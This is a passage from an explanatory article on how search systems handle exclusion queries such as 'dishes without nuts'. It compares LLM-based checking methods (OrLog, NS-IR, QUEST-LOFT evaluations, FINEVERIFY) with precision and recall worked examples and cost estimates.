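A safer approach is to gather candidates without the exclusion and then examine each one. Suppose a search returns 200 candidates, including all 40 correct items, and a checker judges both correct and wrong items accurately 95% of the time:

correct items kept: 0.95 × 40 = 38

wrong items kept: 0.05 × 160 = 8

precision: 38 / (38 + 8) ≈ 83%

recall: 38 / 40 = 95%

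If the search had found only 30 of the 40 correct items, the checker would keep about 28.5 of them on average, and recall would fall to 71%. Even a perfect checker would reach only 75%. This is why Degenhart and colleagues got near-perfect rankings from a language model when they supplied every correct item, even though retrievers missed most of those items.

Precision depends heavily on the share of candidates that are correct. On *QUEST*, a good retriever's first 100 results contain only about four correct items. A checker that accepts 95% of correct items and 5% of wrong ones would keep 3.8 of those four and 4.8 of the 96 wrong ones, for a precision of 44%. To reach 83%, it would have to accept fewer than 1% of the wrong items. Gathering more candidates improves recall, but keeping precision high then requires a more accurate checker.

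A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first example, an independent check with the same accuracy would leave 36.1 correct items and 0.4 wrong ones on average, raising precision to 99%. But if the menu omits the nuts in a sauce, a second reading of the same menu will probably lead to the same error.

### Judging each condition separately

Hoveyda and colleagues built OrLog to check candidates one condition at a time. A language model first splits the query into simple statements and a logical formula. For example, "non-fantasy parody comedy books" combines three positive conditions (book, parody and comedy) with one negative condition (fantasy).

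For each candidate, OrLog gives a model the item's description and one statement, such as "this is a fantasy book", and asks whether it is true or false. The model doesn't write an answer. OrLog takes the scores z that the model gives to the tokens "True" and "False" and converts them into a probability:

p = exp(z_True) / (exp(z_True) + exp(z_False))

ProbLog, a logic language that works with probabilities, then calculates how likely the item is to satisfy the whole formula. For A \ B, this is p(A) × (1 − p(B)). With invented probabilities for the six-item shop, the calculation might look like this:

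| Item | p(shirt) | p(striped) | Score for "shirt without stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White shirt, listed as "plain" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Denim shirt, pattern not mentioned | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Rugby shirt, listed as "hooped" | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Pinstriped shirt | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The white shirt scores well because its listing supports the answer. The denim shirt scores almost as well, but perhaps only because few denim shirts have stripes. A single probability doesn't distinguish evidence about an item from a guess based on similar items. In a search for dishes without nuts, a dish would score high if "contains nuts" had a low probability, even if no evidence supported that probability.

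OrLog helped only slightly with exclusions. On *QUEST*'s two exclusion templates, it put a correct item first about 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the same model did when asked whether each item satisfied the whole query. OrLog helped most with "or" queries, because the model often treated "or" as "and" when it judged the whole query at once.

Item descriptions mattered more than model size. When OrLog used Llama-3.3-70B and was given only the items' names, it put a correct item first for 16% of queries. That was about half its rate with descriptions and slightly worse than the retriever's original order. The effect of model size varied between model families. With descriptions, Qwen-2.5 reached 30% with either 7 billion or 72 billion parameters, while Mistral's 7-billion version reached 16% and its larger version 27%.

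OrLog generated about 6 tokens for each pair of query and item, compared with about 50 for the model that judged the whole query. The researchers base their claim of a 90% reduction in tokens on this difference. But the count leaves out the text that the model reads, and OrLog has to process a description once for each condition, so the saving in computation is probably smaller.

*Logical Consistency is Vital* (2025) proposes a related method, NS-IR, which reranks documents by how well they agree logically with the query. It uses first-order logic, in which "shirt without stripes" becomes:

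Shirt(x) ∧ ¬Striped(x)

A listing for a pinstriped shirt contradicts this formula even though its wording is similar to the query's. The paper introduced NegConstraint, the collection used to test DEO above, and reports that NS-IR improved results both on it and on ordinary web search. But logic alone can't settle whether the denim shirt matches, because a listing that doesn't mention a pattern neither confirms nor contradicts "not striped".

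### Checking every item on a list

Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, tested item-by-item checks on complete lists. They used 100 *QUEST* questions and a small collection of 328 entities, and corrected the answer lists by hand. For each question, Gemini 1.5 Pro received the 40 most similar documents:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Lists exactly right |
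|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list | 0.79 | 0.72 | 41% |
| Writes a list with evidence for and against each candidate | 0.92 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Same, followed by a separate check of each candidate | 0.93 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Checks every document separately | 0.74 | 0.91 | 43% |
| Same, with reasoning before each answer | 0.86 | 0.84 | 49% |

Asking for evidence brought most of the improvement and took only one call to the model. The separate checks that followed added little. Checking all 40 documents separately found the most correct items but also more wrong ones, and it took 40 calls. It may still be the better choice when missing an item is a serious problem, as in a literature review.

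The smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, depended more on reasoning. When it checked every document without reasoning first, its precision was 0.47. With reasoning, precision rose to 0.84, while recall fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

These results are encouraging but come from an easy setting. The collection had about a thousandth as many entities as the full *QUEST* collection, and the documents contained only passages that annotators had marked as relevant to a question. The researchers also did not report results for exclusion queries separately.

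An early method of this kind relied on what the model had learned in training. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test it, answers them and then revises the draft. One test asked for people with a given profession who were born in a given city. Scales and colleagues cite the method's result on a simplified version of *QUEST* whose queries contain no "and", "or" or "not". The method raised Llama 65B's precision from 0.12 to 0.22, so nearly four in five of the items the model listed were still wrong. A model that has wrongly learned that puffins are flightless may well repeat the error when it checks its own list.

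### Separating "not found" from "contradicted"

Newer systems look for evidence and can report that they found none. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a search agent produce several candidate answers to a question. Their method splits the question into conditions, searches for evidence on whether each candidate meets them, and labels each condition supported, contradicted or not found. It chooses the candidate with the largest share of supported conditions and stops early if one candidate meets them all.

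With detailed checks and up to four attempts, average accuracy on four sets of research questions rose from 59.2% to 67.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 71.3% to 76.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of this gain came from having several attempts. The models reached 66.3% and 76.8% when they combined four answers into one without the checks, so the checks added only 1.1 and 0.1 points. But the checks cost less than combining the answers, and their advantage on BrowseComp-Plus grew with the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

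Counting "not found" as support lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.5% to 50.5%, which removed nearly all of the method's benefit. Gemini's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. Giving "not found" half credit made almost no difference.

In a sample of wrong answers from GPT-5-mini, 3 of 60 conditions were labeled contradicted and 31 were labeled not found. A filter that removed only contradicted answers would have missed most of the problems. When a query asks for something absent, such as a dish without nuts, this is a reason not to accept a dish just because a search found no mention of nuts.

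Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of each model's labels, close to the accuracy in the worked example. But the review implies that 20 of the conditions Gemini checked lacked support, and Gemini had marked four of them (20%) as supported. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was one in 35. These samples are small, but they show that the errors that let wrong items through can be more common than the overall error rate suggests.

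FineVerify chooses a single answer, and Zhao and colleagues say that sets of answers may need different checks and scoring. A system that returns a set can't stop at the first item that passes, and it also has to handle every item whose evidence is incomplete.

### Combining the methods

The results so far suggest a procedure for requests such as "dishes without nuts":

1. Separate the positive condition (dishes) from the excluded feature (nuts), and define what the feature includes, such as almonds in a sauce.
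2. Search on the positive condition and gather many candidates. Add searches for labels such as "nut-free", but don't remove pages that mention nuts.
3. Check each item against its own evidence and label it "has it", "lacks it" or "unknown".
4. Look for better evidence on the unknown items. Show any that remain unknown separately from those that lack the feature.

An item should get the label "lacks it" only if a reliable source says so or if the source meets the completeness rule:

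| Dish | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Walnut salad | walnuts in the name | has it |
| Lentil soup | full allergen list with no nuts | lacks it |
| Tomato tart | menu says "nut-free" | lacks it |
| Leeks with romesco | short description, no allergen list | unknown |

If the restaurant then confirms that its romesco contains almonds, the label for the leeks changes to "has it". Whether to accept an item that remains unknown depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

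When everything with the excluded feature appears on a short, complete list, as with the Oxford professorship described earlier, a system can remove the items on that list from the candidates. This takes less work than searching for evidence about each candidate.

Researchers have tested most parts of this procedure separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing the excluded name from the query greatly reduced violations and hardly affected recall. Scales and colleagues tested item-by-item checks on complete lists, and Zhao and colleagues tested three labels on single answers. The weakest part is judging whether a source is complete, since the small models tested on CROWN-QA usually failed when the text only implied that something was missing. None of these studies tested the whole procedure on absence constraints with a realistic set of candidates.

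Zhao and colleagues give GPT-5-mini's prices as $0.25 per million tokens read, $2 per million tokens written and $10 per thousand web searches. At those prices, a system that checks 200 items, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 for each, would spend roughly 5 cents on reading and 4 cents on writing. If 50 items remain unknown and each needs two web searches, the searches would add $1, plus the cost of reading the pages they return. A service could reduce this by searching further only for the items a user is considering.
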